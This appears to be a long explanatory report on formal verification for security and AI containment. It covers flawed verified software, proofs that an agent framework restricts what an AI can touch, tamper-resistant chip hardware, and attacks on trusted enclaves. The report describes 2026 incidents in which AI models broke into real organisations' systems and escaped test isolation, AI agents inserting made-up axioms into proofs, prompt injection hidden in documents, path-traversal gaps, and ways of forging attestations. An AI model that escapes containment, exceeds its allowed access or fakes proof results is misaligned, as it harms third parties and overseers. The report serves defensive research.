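*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), a paper from Symbolic Software, raised the total to thirteen flaws, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. One of the nine caused real decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum code. Symbolic Software is not neutral. It released a competitor to hpke-rs in May 2026 and complained that Cryspen had blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes, while Bhargavan asked reviewers to work constructively and be patient. Cryspen still fixed many of the flaws and credited Kobeissi for several of the reports. Bhargavan later told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories", as quoted in flyingpenguin's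 *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*.

Wrong specifications are common elsewhere too. According to *DafnyCert*, a tool called IronSpec found ten specification bugs in six verified systems. Each bug allowed an incorrect program to pass verification. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) found faults in 80 reference specifications of a Lean benchmark for AI-written code. One was supposed to define the median, but for lists of even length it defined the midpoint between the smallest and largest values. For the list 1, 2, 3, 10, that gives 5.5 instead of 2.5.

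*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) ran hidden tests on AI-written Rust programs that had already passed verification, with safeguards to tie each proof to an external specification. On one set of problems, 11.48% of the programs failed, and on another, 14.82% failed. The paper treats these figures as a rough measure of how often a verified program doesn't do what people wanted, because a test can fail for reasons other than a wrong specification.

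### False assumptions about compilers and processors

To verify libcrux's newer algorithms, a tool called hax translates their Rust code into F*, a language designed for proofs, and the checker works on that translation rather than directly on the Rust. *The Verification Facade* (2026), by the firm Symbolic Software, uses small programs to demonstrate what checking the translation can miss.

In one demonstration, a number grows too large for its variable. The translated version of the Rust program stops, but a normal release build silently wraps the number round to a wrong value and keeps running.

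Another example concerns the cipher ChaCha20, which rotates the bits of a number by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places. The proof library specified only that a rotation returns a 32-bit number, not which number. A weak version of the cipher that rotated by 15, 11, 7 and 6 places would therefore have passed the same proof. Symbolic Software built these examples itself, so they are not evidence of bugs in shipped code. It also accepts that hax gives genuine guarantees for simpler functions.

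Models of hardware can also be wrong. *DafnyCert* notes that the verified C compiler CompCert used a model of PowerPC processors that set no limit on the size of a number stored inside an instruction. Real instructions can hold only a limited number of bits.

Verified programs also rely on a runtime, the support code that manages memory while they run. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an experiment that found a memory overflow in Lean's runtime. The bug affected every version of Lean released up to then, and may have affected any Lean program that handles arrays of bytes.

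### A claim of 62 instructions and a proof of 51

SP1 Hypercube, made by Succinct Labs, runs a program and produces a short cryptographic proof that it ran correctly, so others can trust the result without rerunning the program. The program consists of instructions for RISC-V, a standard processor design. SP1 checks these instructions with tables of equations, which its developers call "chips" although they are software.

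In October 2025 Succinct announced that it and the security firm Nethermind had verified "the correctness of all of the core RV-64 chips" in Lean, covering 62 instructions. In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, published by the Ethereum Foundation, Gunton (2026) worked out what they had actually proved.

The theorems covered soundness, meaning that if SP1's equations accept a step, that step does what the official RISC-V specification requires. They did not cover completeness, which would mean that SP1 can handle every valid step. Each theorem also covered only one instruction. Applying them to a whole program requires trusting SP1's handling of memory and the links between its chips, both of which Succinct listed among its assumptions.

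The bug was in how SP1 handled JALR, an instruction that jumps to an address. The processor adds two numbers and then sets the last binary digit of the sum to zero, so a sum of 1001 sends it to address 1000. SP1 left out the second step and then required the address to be divisible by 4, so the part of SP1 that produces proofs crashed on 1001.

The JALR theorem assumed that the original sum was divisible by 4, so it never applied to 1001 or any other odd sum. According to a comment in the code, the developers still had to prove this assumption. Somebody could have used the bug to stop the service, but not to get a false result accepted. A standard test suite exposed it, and Succinct fixed it in the next release.

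Alex Hicks then used an AI agent to go through the other theorems. Combined with the JALR finding, the audit gave this tally:

| Instructions | Claimed | Completely proved | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | 41 | 40 | One theorem had contradictory assumptions |
| Jumps, branches and related | 10 | 7 | Two had no theorem; JALR's left out valid inputs |
| Memory | 11 | 4 | Six had unfinished proofs; one had no theorem |

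The contradictory theorem assumed that the same table entry was both 0 and 1, which is impossible, so the theorem was true but proved nothing about the instruction. A copying error caused this, and the instruction itself worked correctly. Four of the six unfinished memory proofs also had the wrong specification. They described loading one byte where the instruction loads two or four.

Nethermind was responsible for the arithmetic group and Succinct for the other 21 instructions, of which it had fully proved 11. Gunton credits Succinct with stating many of its assumptions but calls parts of the announcement misleading. The problem is not limited to Succinct. Researchers at zkSecurity observe that formal verification of systems like SP1 has so far concentrated on soundness.

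### Does proof at least confine the bugs?

Bhargavan argues that verification rules out whole classes of bugs in large parts of a program, so people can concentrate on the rest. The best evidence Bhargavan offers is HACL*, an older cryptographic library used in Firefox and Linux. Its 245,000 lines of verified code generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly, and it has another 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years the developers twice found bugs in the specifications, while users more commonly found bugs in the unverified C. If that record is right, most of the bugs came from little more than 1% of the library's C and assembly.

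The experiment that exposed the bug in Lean's runtime had a similar result. It tested lean-zip, a file-compression program that AI agents had written and verified. A Claude agent ran the program on more than 105 million test inputs and found no memory errors in the program's own code. Apart from the runtime bug, the agent found one flaw that could crash the program, in unverified code that reads archive files.

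That is encouraging, but the theorems may be only partly responsible, since Lean is designed to prevent most memory errors. One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. It doesn't cover compressed files that an attacker writes by hand.

A better comparison would test verified and ordinary code of the same kind. Yang and colleagues came close in 2011 when they tested C compilers: they found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation passes but did find some in its unverified front end. Recent studies mostly measure what verification finds in existing code, and their results vary:

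- *Do Unit Proofs Work?* (2025) applied 73 small proofs to four embedded operating systems written in C and exposed 19 new memory-safety defects. The median proof took 72 minutes to develop.
- *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities. Rust's existing tests had apparently caught them already.
- *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes an AI agent that could not finish a proof about a hash function because the code really was wrong. The bug appeared only when a program requested output in several pieces, and the agent suggested a one-line fix.

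None of these studies compares defect rates in matched verified and unverified programs, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The evidence supports the idea that proof confines bugs to the code it doesn't cover, as long as someone runs the proof and states honestly what it covers. But the remaining bugs can be just as serious. The counter in hpke-rs, for example, could expose messages even if the cipher underneath it was correct.

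### What a buyer should ask to see

"Formally verified" means little to a buyer without the details behind it. At a minimum, the seller should be able to provide:

- **The theorem, in formal and plain language.** Gunton recommends a few theorems about the whole system, because it is hard to work out what dozens of small ones add up to. The buyer should also ask whether the theorem covers availability, and whether anyone has tested the specification with deliberately wrong programs.
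- **The assumptions, including every axiom.** An axiom is a statement that the checker accepts without proof. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), AI agents had inserted eleven made-up axioms, which an audit caught. The final version still had 41 axioms, and a buyer should want a reason for each one. Lean can print such a list. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a fake proof that Lean marked as correct, but the list showed that it relied on an extra axiom about compiled code.
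- **The unverified parts.** These include wrappers, fallback code for particular processors, and the tools that translate or compile the program. The seller should show how it tests each of them, and on which machines.
- **A record of the check.** The record should identify the exact version of the product and show that the checker ran on every module. For SP1, Gunton could find the version of Lean but not the version of SP1 that the developers had translated into it.

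## Provable limits on what an AI agent can touch

A secure login program keeps strangers out of a computer, but it doesn't restrict an AI agent that the owner has let in. An agent is an AI model connected to software that carries out the model's requests, such as to read a file, run a program or make a payment. A model can make a harmful request by mistake, on purpose, or because somebody hid an instruction in a document it was reading. The damage depends on which requests the software carries out.

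### Least privilege as a specification

The usual defence is the principle of least privilege, under which every program or user should have only the access its legitimate purpose requires. Tegmark and Omohundro call this a cornerstone of computer security, but complain that people routinely ignore it and that some AI systems get almost unrestricted access to the world. They ask whether the principle can be turned into a formal specification that secure hardware would enforce.

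Half of it can. Write A(c) for the permissions that a component c holds, and N(c) for the permissions it needs. Least privilege then requires

A(c) ⊆ N(c) for every component c.

A(c) is a list, and engineers know how to prove that a component never gets anything beyond its list, as in the authority confinement theorem for seL4. N(c) is harder to determine because it depends on what the component is for. For a small program with one job, an engineer can read the code and work out what it needs. An agent gets its task in ordinary English, often after somebody has set its permissions. "Pay this month's invoices" clearly requires access to a bank account, but nobody can say in advance which payees and amounts the job will involve.

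So in practice a person writes the list, and the proof shows only that the system enforces it. Someone still has to judge whether the list could be shorter.

### Leaving the AI out of the proof

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) proved that an agent framework enforces limits on what the agent can touch. The framework is the software that passes requests from an AI model to the outside world. It is ordinary code, so engineers can verify it even though nobody can verify the model.

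The Dafny proof represents the AI model as a procedure with no code inside. The procedure is specified only as returning a value of type Action, so Dafny has to check the framework against every value of that type. The proof therefore holds whether the action is helpful, mistaken or an attempt to steal data. Verification researchers call this technique "havoc", and the seL4 proof treats user programs in much the same way.

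At each step, the framework starts in a state s, receives an action a, produces an event e and moves to a new state s′. The event is whatever happens in the outside world. If the framework refuses the action, e has no effect. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) defines which steps are acceptable. Because the policy covers e, it restricts what the framework does as well as what the framework writes in its own records.

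Moon and Varshney describe the framework twice, as a short abstract model and as a more detailed machine, and connect the two by refinement, as the seL4 team did. Their refinement also requires that matching steps have the same action, and that the detailed step obey the real policy whenever the abstract step obeys the abstract policy.

The theorem, in words, is this:

Suppose the abstract model satisfies its policy for every possible sequence of actions, and the detailed machine refines the model. Then every step of the detailed machine satisfies the real policy, no matter what chose the actions.

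The proof takes any run of the detailed machine and gives the same actions to the abstract model. By refinement, each step of the run has a matching abstract step. The abstract model satisfies its policy for every sequence of actions, so each abstract step is acceptable. By the condition on the policies, each step of the original run is therefore acceptable too. The theorem covers every sequence of actions, including any cleverer one that a more capable AI might choose.

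To apply the theorem to a real agent, Moon and Varshney must also assume that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the checked interface and appears in the model as an event. They call this assumption effect exclusivity and do not prove it. The trusted base also includes the policy, Dafny and its compiler, and the code that turns the AI model's text into an Action, but not the AI model, its training or its prompts.

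### The framework they verified

The framework was PocketFlow, a minimal open-source project that represents an agent's work as a graph of steps. The verified version accepts four kinds of action. Its policy lets the agent read files only under a chosen folder, use only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a fixed number of steps. Dafny compiled the verified code into Python. When Moon and Varshney ran the compiled code on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events. The developers ran this test themselves, whereas the HACMS aircraft was attacked by outside hackers.

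Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs. Moon and Varshney hid the implementation from the AI while it wrote the safety property, because an AI that can see the code might write a specification that just restates it. They also added three automatic checks. The specification had to be valid Dafny, and verification had to fail when they emptied the proof and again when they planted a plausible mistake in it.

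Moon and Varshney tried this on two agents, one that reads files and one that looks up documents to answer questions. They ran each with the implementation hidden and again with it visible. Dafny verified every path through both agents, in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds each. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. That is very little work compared with the person-years behind seL4, but PocketFlow is also far simpler than a kernel. Moon and Varshney say the real test will be frameworks with dozens of kinds of action.

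One of the verified specifications was partly empty. The document agent kept a list of the documents it had read, but the template for the safety property had a place only for a list of tool calls. When the AI couldn't see the implementation, it treated each document as a tool call and proved that it was on the approved list. When the AI could see the implementation, it identified the mismatch and left the list of tool calls empty. That specification passed all three automatic checks, but the statement "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" was true because there were no recorded tool calls, and nothing in the property restricted which documents the agent read.

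### An agent that reads a folder

Suppose an agent has to summarise the reports in the folder /work/reports and must never send them out. The owner gives it two actions: read(path), and show(text), which displays text on the owner's screen. The policy permits read events only for paths inside the folder and permits no network events.

The proof is another induction. At the start, no forbidden event has happened. If the next action is a read, the framework checks the path and either opens the file or does nothing. If the next action is a show, the framework displays the text. Neither action produces a network event, so no run of any length contains one. If a report contains a hidden instruction to email the folder to a stranger, the AI model may try to follow it, but the framework has no action for sending email.

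The theorem still depends on what "inside the folder" means. In the PocketFlow proof, a path is inside a folder if its text begins with the folder's path. By that rule, /work/reports-private/pay.txt is inside /work/reports, and so is /work/reports/../pay.txt, where the two dots mean "go up one folder", although both files are actually outside it. A correct rule would first convert each path to a standard form and then compare it folder by folder.

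"Never send them out" needs the same care. If the AI model runs on another company's servers, the framework sends the reports there whenever it asks the model what to do next. In the proof, this is only a call to the empty procedure, so it doesn't count as an event. The program that displays the summary could also leak data if it automatically loads images from web addresses in the text. Effect exclusivity is false unless the owner closes such routes or includes them in the formal model.

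The choice of actions matters even more. If the owner adds a tool that can run any command, the agent can do whatever the command line can do, so the proof still holds but guarantees very little. Moon and Varshney accept this and conclude that much of the safety work moves to designing a narrow interface.

They also exclude timing leaks, concurrency (several things happening at once), hardware faults, and bugs in Python or the operating system. They therefore recommend also running the agent inside a conventional sandbox, which restricts the whole process at a lower level. Sandboxes have weaknesses too, and Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw disclosed in April 2026 after going unnoticed for nearly a decade.

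The method does not cover lies and manipulation, because they depend on what the text means. The agent in the example could show its owner a false summary, or persuade them to email the reports to someone.

### Cedar and the people who write the rules

In a large organisation, thousands of access rules may change every week, and nobody wants to redo a proof each time. One solution is to verify the program that applies the rules and let people edit the rules separately. Amazon did this with Cedar, an access-policy language that it released as open source in 2023. A Cedar rule for the folder example could be:

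`permit(principal == Agent::"summariser", action == Action::"read", resource in Folder::"reports");`

Before each action, the application uses Cedar's engine to check whether the rules allow it. Amazon's developers wrote a model of the engine, first in Dafny and later in Lean, and proved that it denies every request unless a "permit" rule applies, that any applicable "forbid" rule overrides all permits, and that the order of the rules makes no difference. They also proved that if Cedar's validator accepts a rule, evaluating it will not cause certain kinds of error.

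Customers run a separate engine written in Rust. The developers have not proved that it matches the model, but they compare the two on many random inputs. In 2024 they reported that the proofs had exposed four bugs in the validator and random testing had found 21 more in various parts of Cedar.

Cedar's proofs don't show whether a particular rule is wise. If an employee saves the payroll in the reports folder, Cedar will correctly let the agent read it. Analysis tools can help the person who writes the rules, for example by checking whether a new set of rules permits anything the old set did not, but a person still has to decide whether the agent should have that access. The proofs also don't cover effect exclusivity, which here requires the application to check with Cedar before every action, give it accurate information about who is asking, and enforce its decision.

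### Securing a system and proving it harmless

All these guarantees concern events at a boundary that the engineers have modelled. A proof can show that the agent never calls the payment interface in any run, because those calls are events within the framework, but whether the agent's actions harm systems elsewhere depends on the world outside that boundary.

A commenter in a 2024 online debate about provable safety used the example of a database server to explain why it is hard to prove that a program won't harm other computers. A program can carry a proof that it has no buffer overflows, or that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. But suppose the proof has to show that the program never sends a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in an old MySQL database server somewhere on the internet. The proof checker doesn't contain the code of every server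 the program might contact, so it is unclear how anyone could write the specification.

The commenter thought that proving a program's own security was much more realistic. The two tasks look similar when written out:

- **Securing a server S:** for every input x, S handles x safely.
- **Proving an agent harmless:** for every server S, and every input x that the agent can send, S handles x safely.

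To prove a server secure, its owner needs a model of only that server. The maker of an AI agent would need a model of every server, including its undiscovered bugs, to prove that the agent can't harm any of them. But if every owner proved their own server secure, the agent would be harmless to all of them and its maker would not need a separate proof.

Omohundro favours roughly this route. In the same debate, Omohundro denied claiming that formal methods can guarantee any safety property one might want. Omohundro proposed choosing precise but coarse safety criteria, placing formally verified gatekeepers between the AI and the devices it controls, and hardening infrastructure so that even malicious AI systems cannot do harm through it. I think this is a fair but partial answer to the database argument, because it leaves the old MySQL server exposed until its owner replaces it.

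Some harms also fall outside any one system's specification. Omohundro's list of ways to misuse self-driving cars includes using several to block a road. Even if each car's gatekeeper ensured that the car stopped safely and hit nothing, the cars together would still block the road.

Narrow guarantees are possible despite a well-known impossibility result. Alfonseca and colleagues argued that nobody can ensure that a sufficiently complex AI never performs an unsafe action. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objects to popular summaries that treated this as ruling out complex AI systems without unintended consequences. The result concerns a general procedure for judging any program. Containment can be proved without judging the AI, because the proof covers the framework the AI acts through. The folder agent's framework,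 for example, has no network action, whichever AI model supplies the requests.

### The misconfigured tests of 2026

A series of accidents in 2026 shows why effect exclusivity matters. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the company asked Claude models to break into fictional targets and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online. Neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that built the tests knew this. Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

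Anthropic found these incidents in July by reviewing 141,006 test runs. The search missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

A proof like Moon and Varshney's would probably not have prevented these break-ins. The models needed broad access to tools for the exercise, so limiting them to a short list of actions wasn't practical. The important restriction was that no traffic should leave the test network. Engineers could have proved that a firewall program blocks all outgoing traffic, but the proof would have assumed that all traffic went through the firewall and that nobody had set it to allow the connection. At least one of those assumptions was false in these break-ins.

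Trying to prove that the actual network settings allowed no route from any test machine to a public internet address could have helped. If the error was in the settings, the proof would have failed and exposed it. But if the settings file was out of date, the proof would have succeeded and the machines would still have been online. Trying to reach an outside address from each machine would help catch either problem. Anthropic lists careful validation of every internet path before the tests, and live monitoring during them, among the measures that could have helped.

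The incidents do support the case for safeguards that don't depend on the AI's intentions or judgement. In July, Anthropic thought that the models had attacked real systems mainly because they believed the simulation story. In September, after further experiments, it concluded instead that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended, and this holds under either explanation. Anthropic's tests also found that monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed one incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated, whereas a firewall that checks only addresses is unaffected by such reasoning.

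Two other cases from the same summer would have needed different proofs. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software vulnerability, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If engineers had tried to prove that the vulnerable component met a specification ruling out the flaw, the attempt would have exposed the flaw before any model did.

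The other case came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. The institute could still have proved that the model used only the access it had been given. To rule out the harm, it would have needed either a much shorter list of permitted destinations and requests, or a specification of what it means not to harm anyone else on the internet, which nobody knows how to write.

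## Hardware that detects tampering and erases its keys

Software safeguards such as a verified kernel or agent framework are designed for machines whose owners want them to work. The owner of a chip that must stay in one country, or stop working when its licence lapses, may want to defeat those restrictions and be able to take the chip apart. Whether they succeed depends largely on whether they can extract a secret key from the device.

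### Why so much rests on one key

The secret key is the private half of a pair. The device signs messages with it, and anybody who has the matching public key can check the signatures but cannot produce them. Geofences, kill switches and trustworthy sensors all use such signatures:

- For a geofence, a trusted computer nearby can send the chip a random number and time the signed reply. With a copy of the key, the owner could reply from a laptop near that computer while the chip runs abroad.
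- For a kill switch, the issuer can renew a chip's licence only after receiving a signed report of how the chip was used. With the key, the owner could sign false reports and keep collecting licences.
- A sensor such as a camera can sign every picture it takes. With the key, anybody could sign a fake one.

A valid signature shows only that someone with the key signed the message. To conclude that the device signed it, the recipient has to assume that nobody has copied the key. A kill switch fails if the owner can bypass the chip's licence check, so the hardware has to protect that check as well as the key.

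### From a new key to a dead chip

Ideally the chip creates its own key from a random number generator, so that no copy exists elsewhere, and the manufacturer records only the public half. Alternatively, a physically unclonable function computes the key from tiny differences between one piece of hardware and the next. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a version based on the electrical properties of a wire mesh in the device's casing. Cutting the casing changes these properties, so the chip can no longer compute its key. This works without a battery, but computing the key can take seconds, which may be too slow to stop some attacks.

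The chip must also check that it starts with the right software, because malicious software could misuse the key without copying it. Samsung's KNOX phones, described in *Secure Containers in Android* (2016), start from a small program in permanent memory that checks Samsung's signature on the next program before loading it. Each stage then checks the one after it. If a check fails, the phone permanently changes an electronic fuse and will never again open its protected storage. Many devices also reject old versions of their software, which might contain known flaws. However, Petrie and Aarne note that a well-timed disturbance of the power supply can make a signature check pass when it should fail. A common defence is to repeat the check.

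The device can then prove to outsiders what it is running, through attestation. The outsider sends a random number n. The chip computes h, a short fingerprint of the software it loaded, and returns h with a signature on the pair (h, n). The outsider checks three things:

1. The signature matches a public key that the manufacturer has certified.
2. The fingerprint h is on a list of approved software.
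3. The number n is the one just sent, so the reply is not a recording of an old one.

An attacker could let a user verify a legitimate server through a genuine attestation but divert the user's data to a compromised server. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports this problem with attestation over encrypted internet connections, citing research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

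To protect the key from physical attack, designers surround the chip with tamper sensors. A long conductor can wind through the whole enclosure, so that a drill would break it or change its electrical properties. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation, odd voltages and sudden temperature changes. A battery keeps the sensors working when someone unplugs the device.

When a sensor detects an attack, the device erases its keys (zeroization). This is a race, which the device wins only if

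time to detect + time to erase < time for the attacker to reach the key.

Zeroization stops the owner from impersonating the device, but an AI chip may still be able to compute without its key, which is enough for an owner who wants only the computing power. Petrie and Aarne therefore discuss ways to disable the chip permanently. Charged capacitors could send a destructive voltage through it. Thousands or millions of tiny "antifuses", which form a permanent connection when triggered, could make its circuits unusable, but the manufacturer would have to design them into the chip. A more experimental idea is to coat the chip with nanothermite, which burns hot enough to destroy it.

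### The flexHEG design

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, applies these ideas to AI chips. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) developed it from a concept of Dalrymple's in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, in work commissioned by ARIA. An AI chip, its memory and a much simpler "guarantee processor" would sit inside one sealed enclosure. The guarantee processor could sign statements about what the AI chip has done and enforce rules by blocking the chip.

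In the version that Petrie and Aarne consider most robust, all data and instructions reach the AI chip through the guarantee processor. It also encrypts everything that leaves the enclosure, in these steps:

1. The operator declares which chips need to send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of its approved recipients.
3. It creates a random session key and sends it to each recipient, encrypted with that recipient's public key.
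4. It encrypts outgoing data with the session key, so only approved chips can read it.

This encryption would not be very expensive. The fast links of an Nvidia H100 chip carry about 900 billion bytes per second, and encrypting a byte takes roughly 75 operations. The chip can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations per second, so the cost is

(900 × 10^9 × 75) / (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 3% of its computing power.

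The guarantee processors could also enforce a limit on the total computation used to train a model. If each chip kept only a single running total, some work would be counted twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back. A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the two chips have performed only 3,000 operations. Petrie and Aarne propose that each guarantee processor keep a table with a separate count for every chip and send it along with the data. The recipient keeps the higher of the two counts for each chip. A's table then shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the table would take up only about 30 megabytes.

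The rules can change after the chips are installed. A guarantee processor would accept an update only if at least k of n named parties had signed it, so no company or government could change the rules alone. Important changes could require more signatures than minor ones. Owners might ignore an update they disliked, so the processor could block the chip unless updates arrived regularly, such as every three months. Petrie and Aarne also consider a minimum level of service that nobody could revoke. This would protect owners from abusive rules, but nobody could fix a security flaw in it without the owners' cooperation.

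FlexHEG would not detect every harmful use. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches for software vulnerabilities, which may run the same computation whether someone plans to repair them or exploit them.

### Cost and development time

Petrie and Aarne outline a research programme costing $10 million to $100 million, with these estimates of the work involved:

| Project | Person-years |
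|---|---|
| Enclosure that shows signs of tampering | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor, including a study of existing options | 12–44 |
| Reliable log of what the AI chips compute | about 24 |
| Automatic checks of the log against the rules | 14 or more |

The total is roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts. One rough guess is that developers would typically tolerate a 1–2% increase in cost, or 5% if regulations required it.

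Petrie and Aarne thought that deploying flexHEG could take two to four years if engineers could easily add it to existing hardware. If manufacturers had to build it into new chips, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of work to replace the old ones in frontier AI development. Petrie and Aarne were aiming for large-scale deployment by 2027. Counting from the report's publication in April 2025, only the fastest deployment on existing hardware would meet that target.

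The enclosure in this programme would also do less than the full design. It would be tamper-evident, so inspectors could see signs of an attack, but it would not necessarily erase keys or disable the chip. That may be enough against a company that wants to cheat secretly, but it would not stop a government that openly abandons a treaty and breaks open its chips.

### What engineers can prove

The logic that handles the keys is well suited to proof. The closest existing examples are hardware security modules, small devices that keep a key and do one job with it, such as signing certificates. *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement* (Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2022) verified three simple modules with a framework called Knox. One generates the temporary codes that people use to log in. Its hardware design and software total about 3,300 lines, while its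 specification takes only 10, excluding the definition of the standard algorithm for the codes.

The proof covers timing leaks, like the one that let an attacker guess a password letter by letter. It compares two situations:

- **Real:** the attacker is connected to the actual circuit and can set every input wire and read every output wire at each tick of its clock.
- **Ideal:** the attacker is connected to an emulator, which doesn't know the secret key. The emulator can only ask the specification for permitted answers, such as the signature on a particular message.

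The device passes if there is an emulator that no attacker could tell apart from the real circuit. Suppose the circuit takes one extra tick whenever the first bit of the key is 1. The emulator has no access to that bit, so it cannot reproduce the delay, and the proof fails. If the proof succeeds, an attacker watching the wires learns nothing about the key beyond what the specification permits.

Attestation requires public-key signatures, whose mathematics was too complex for Knox to handle. Its successor, Parfait, handles them by splitting the proof into stages. In *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (2024), Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues describe the device at five levels of detail, from the specification down to the circuit. They prove that each level leaks nothing more than the level above it, and that these results combine into one theorem about the whole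 device. They verified a certificate signer and a password hasher, each on two processors. The signer on the larger processor has 2,300 lines of software and 13,500 lines of hardware design, and its specification is 40 lines long.

Checking the signer took a computer 80 to 100 hours, and adapting the system to the second processor took a developer only two hours. The verified signer is slower than two commercial devices, producing 1.1 signatures per second compared with their 13 or so. Most of the difference comes from the verified compiler, since an ordinary compiler raised the speed to 8.1 signatures per second.

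These processors are small and simple, and Athalye and colleagues say that faster, more complicated ones would need new techniques. *Specification and Verification of Strong Timing Isolation of Hardware Enclaves* (Lau, Bourgeat and colleagues, 2024) makes some progress towards this by proving that programs on a multicore design cannot leak information to each other through timing.

Parfait's main weakness, for a chip whose owner may be hostile, is its adversary model. It assumes an attacker who has taken over the computer that the module is connected to. Its proofs don't cover physical attacks, or leaks through power use, heat or radio waves. An owner with the device on a workbench could attack it physically and measure those leaks.

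The proofs also apply to the design, and the factory might produce a different chip. Tegmark and Omohundro cite an attack that hides an extra capacitor in a chip. A rare instruction gradually charges the capacitor until it opens a back door, which a proof about the original design would not cover. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the guarantee processor's design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips.

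### What only testing can show

Nobody has a comparable proof for the enclosure. The proof Tegmark and Omohundro hope for would require a model of every tool an attacker might use and its effect on every sensor. Engineers test an enclosure by attacking it in as many ways as they can think of and checking whether it responds. One prototype described by Petrie and Aarne detects intrusions from changes in radio signals inside the enclosure, but its developers had tested it only with metal probes.

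The main standard is FIPS 140, a US government standard with four levels for devices that handle cryptographic keys. Level 2 requires visible evidence of tampering, and level 3 requires the device to erase its keys when someone opens a cover. At level 4, the device must detect penetration from any direction and withstand abnormal voltages and temperatures. A certificate means that a laboratory tested the device against these requirements, but the device may still be vulnerable to attack.

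According to Petrie and Aarne, IBM and Private Machines sold the only four devices that had a level 4 rating in April 2025. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. The manufacturers reveal little about how their protection works, so it is hard for outsiders to judge. Petrie and Aarne think state-backed attackers could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but they cannot estimate how much effort each device would take. This matters because an attack that takes a month per chip is of little use to someone with 100,000 chips.

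AI chips are also harder to enclose than small security devices. A single Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through the same enclosure wall that keeps drills out. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting air through a metal foam that blocks any straight path to the chip, or using a sealed loop of liquid that passes its heat out through the wall.

Sealed enclosures also make repairs difficult. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 chips had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected ones. An enclosure that nobody may open needs either spare chips inside or a way to keep working without the broken ones.

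### Attacks on commercial chips

Intel, AMD and Nvidia already sell chips with attestation as part of confidential computing, which encrypts a customer's data in memory so that even the company running the server cannot read it. In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat much of this protection very cheaply.

A team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham broke Intel's and AMD's protections with a device costing less than 50 euros. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes another attack, on servers with newer memory, using equipment that cost under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. The researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that still counted as fully trusted and up to date, and could then forge attestations for software with no protection. They also took signing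 keys from a protected program on an AMD server.

The attack also affected AI chips. Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's attestation check by presenting another computer's attestation as their own, while running their work without protection. An owner could use the same trick to make a chip appear to follow rules it was breaking.

AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks are out of scope and that it plans no mitigation. Intel (2025) took the same position on the earlier attacks and kept to it after TEE.fail. It added that a security mode on some of its newer processors gives additional protection against attacks like KU Leuven's.

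Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly the threat this technology is supposed to address. The vendors' position is reasonable for a customer who trusts a cloud company to guard its buildings. But it leaves no protection against an owner who wants to break the rules, because the owner decides who enters the building.

Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that a server is in a secure location, or accepting attestations only from particular processors known to be in one. But if the location check relies on a key inside the same chip, someone who has stolen the key may be able to fake the location too. The check therefore needs independent evidence, such as an inspection.

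In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues presented another low-cost attack device in *DDRop*. It takes minutes to install and can interfere with protected programs on both Intel and AMD servers. On Intel servers, it can also forge attestations. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that waiting for robust hardware fixes is unrealistic, partly because Intel has already discontinued, in part for performance reasons, an older design that resisted some of these attacks.

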